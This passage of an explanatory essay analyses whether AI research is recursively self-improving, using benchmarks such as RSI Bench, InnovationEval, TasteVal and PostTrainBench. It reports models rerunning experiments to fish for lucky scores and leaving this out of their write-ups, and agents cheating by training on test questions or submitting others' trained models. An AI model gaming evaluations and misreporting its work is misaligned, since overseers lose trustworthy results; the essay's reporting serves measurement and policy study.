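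A controlled experiment would run the second round twice from the same starting model, once with the old model helping and once with the new one. Suppose the first round gained 10 with the old model's help. The second round gains 6 with the old model's help, because the easy improvements are gone, and 9 with the new model's help. The new model makes the second round 1.5 times as productive, but r is still only 0.9. So a better model can make the next round more productive without the gains compounding.

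Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same two forces with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If staff and compute stay fixed, progress accelerates on its own when

a + b × c > 1, where

- a is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further improvement, which is low when good ideas become harder to find
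- b is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the model's capabilities
- c is the effect of the model's capabilities on the speed of further improvement.

With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the sum is 0.8, so growth slows even though the model is helping. If c doubled, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this effect roughly, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't begun, but the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will begin soon.

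The 9% figure is the weak point because it rests on reports of speedup rather than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say companies could improve the estimate by publishing how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Three tests of AI research

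Outsiders can at least test how well models do the work. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 research tasks from the data company Scale AI, in ten areas that range from choosing training data to making models cheaper to run. The agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours on an H100, a common Nvidia processor for AI. Its score is its improvement on that solution as a share of the largest improvement theoretically possible. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems answered correctly from 11% to 74% gains 63 of the 89 possible percentage points, for a score of 71%.

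OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, though they note that GPT-6.2 Astra's score was up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier.

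Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to RL, because the agent has to invent a better post-training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of two models that had not seen a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After correcting for that and excluding gains made outside the rules, Epoch AI credits it with 15%.

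Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Someone therefore has to check every result, which reduces the time the agents save.

Newer models did not match SDPO either, though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, without naming the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These models had difficulty both finding a new idea and implementing a known one.

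The results look much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose and interpret experiments. The model being tested only describes the experiments, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports back. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same rules, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

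Efficiency here is measured by the compute needed to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are therefore reaching an expert's result much sooner, but their final results are improving no faster than before.

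### How all three results can hold

| Test | What the score compares the model with | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSI Bench | The best score theoretically possible | 29.7% of the gap closed |
| InnovationEval | The gain from one published human method | 15% of that gain |
| TasteVal | The best expert attempt at each task | 2.3 times as efficient |

On a task where the starting solution scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, an expert might reach 20 after 40 hours, while a model reaches 20 after 17 hours and finishes at 28. The model would be 2.3 times as efficient as the expert and would have closed 28% of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect one. The 29.7% figure therefore doesn't show how far models are behind people, because people might close less of that gap.

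InnovationEval sets a different standard because its comparison uses a human method that worked well enough to publish. Many researchers who spend 3,000 GPU-hours on a new idea presumably end up with nothing, but a research program depends on the successes, however rare they are. The comparison also uses only one human method, so the 15% could be very different for another paper.

TasteVal doesn't require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a structural component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. A model can therefore beat experts on TasteVal and still fail to invent something like SDPO.

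The tasks in TasteVal also have a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts did not work under these harder conditions.

Models were also worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The same weakness made InnovationEval's write-ups unreliable, and it matters more when no one supplies a clean test at the end.

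None of the three tests has the model decide which problem is worth working on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer by having the model choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs and comparing its choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

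The low pretraining scores in RSI Bench may matter most for r. A better-pretrained model gains more from each unit of RL, so if agents improve post-training but barely improve pretraining, one of the main sources of further gains would still depend on people. But the benchmark's pretraining tasks are small and may not show what agents could contribute to a full-scale run.

### What better experiments would do to r

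TasteVal comes close to running half of the controlled experiment described above. It gives different models the same tasks, coding agent and computing budget, so it shows how much more a newer model gets out of the same experiments. It doesn't show how much harder the next improvements are to find, or how much the results would improve the next model.

Measured efficiency also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before starting another experiment, unless the current one finished first. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval includes no change, and the total cost rose by 53%. A developer who gives each new model more tokens to think with could mistake the effect of the extra tokens for an improvement in the model.

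Jaffe and Sherburn also used their trend in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point increase on Epoch AI's index, which is growth of about 15% per point. At that rate, progress in a fully automated lab would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

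In another forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the trend raises the chance of runaway progress through better research judgment alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations. Both depend on the assumption that a trend measured on single-processor tasks with clean scores also holds for large-scale research. The second also depends on the assumption that models get better at choosing problems just as fast.

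### Training a model and improving how to train

Improving at tasks through RL is different from improving at designing RL. RL made MiMo better at repairing software, but Xiaomi's engineers discovered that they should freeze the router, and they chose the update rule and the mix of tasks. We can't tell from MiMo's progress within that run whether it could have made those decisions. To test this, researchers could have MiMo design an RL recipe before and after its own training, run both recipes on the same base model with the same amount of compute, and compare the results. A better recipe can also raise the performance limit that a single run approaches, which training longer with the old recipe can't do.

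*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one H100. It finds its own data and picks its own training method. In March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' official versions of those models scored 51.1%. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples gave 18.1%, so most of the agent's gain was also available without training.

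Agents beat the official versions on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's version scores 67%. But the agent had to improve only that one skill, while Google wanted a model that is good at many things. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already trained.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, to do this work better. They collected 350 complete records of training experiments run by agents, keeping a record only if the small model in it had closed more than half the gap between its pretrained and official versions. Fine-tuning on these records raised GLM-5.3's score on a later, six-task version of PostTrainBench from 36.56 to 45.61.

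A successful experiment can still contain bad decisions, so Zheng and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to judge each decision in the records. They trained only on messages in which every decision passed, about three quarters of the total, and kept the others in the text as context. This raised the score further, to 48.24.

GLM-5.3 became better at training models here, whereas Xiaomi's run cannot show that MiMo did. But GLM-5.3 learned through SFT rather than RL, and it trained other models rather than its own successor. There is also only one measured gain, and calculating r requires two. The next step would be to have the improved GLM-5.3 produce new records, train on those at the same cost, and see whether the second gain is larger than the first 11.7 points.

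### Friction, bottlenecks and ceilings

Lambert expects roughly linear progress, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". In the simple model, this means an r close to 1.

One of Lambert's reasons is that agents do well at improving a single number, such as the error on a test set, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when nothing else is allowed to get worse. The Gemma result fits this well, because the agent won by ignoring everything except function calling. Lambert also draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake," the idea that further progress gets harder as researchers understand more about intelligence.

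The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has grown quickly since Lambert wrote in March 2026, which weakens any claim that models are near their limit as researchers. This growth doesn't refute the argument about narrow targets, because TasteVal also gives the model one number to improve.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Their answers are their best case against rapid self-improvement, not necessarily what they expect.

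John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but research then slows down wherever the model still has poor judgment or can't check itself. Suppose a project takes 80 days of programming and 20 days of deciding what to try and what the results mean. A model that makes the programming ten times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the next model makes programming a hundred times faster than it was originally, the project takes 20.8 days, only 1.35 times as fast as with the first model, because the 20 days of deciding remain.

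Figures on code are therefore weak evidence about r. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but research may have sped up by much less. But if models also learn to make the decisions, as TasteVal suggests they are beginning to, the remaining 20 days would shrink too.

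Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, doubts that models will master only what people put into a benchmark or a training environment and remain poor at the rest, because RL already generalizes in practice. If that did happen, RL would keep raising scores without making the models better researchers.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, asked how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If AI researchers only refine a recipe that is already close to its limit, r will fall however many of them there are. To prevent that, they would have to find a different recipe, which is harder than anything InnovationEval tested. Many people expect instead that once an AI is even slightly better than every human researcher, running hundreds of thousands of copies will overcome every other obstacle.

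### A proposed speed limit

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is already happening. He says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. Both can be right, because AI can greatly speed up research while r stays below 1. Amodei can see Anthropic's internal data, but showing what caused the speedup would require the kind of controlled comparison described above.

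In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under such limits, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

Such a wait would lengthen each round without necessarily changing r. Adding three months would make a six-month round 50% longer and a one-month round four times as long, so the rule would slow development most if models had already made the rounds very short. It would slow development less if the older model could keep working during the wait. Enforcing the rule would require someone to decide when a model is "much stronger", which needs better measurements than most developers publish.
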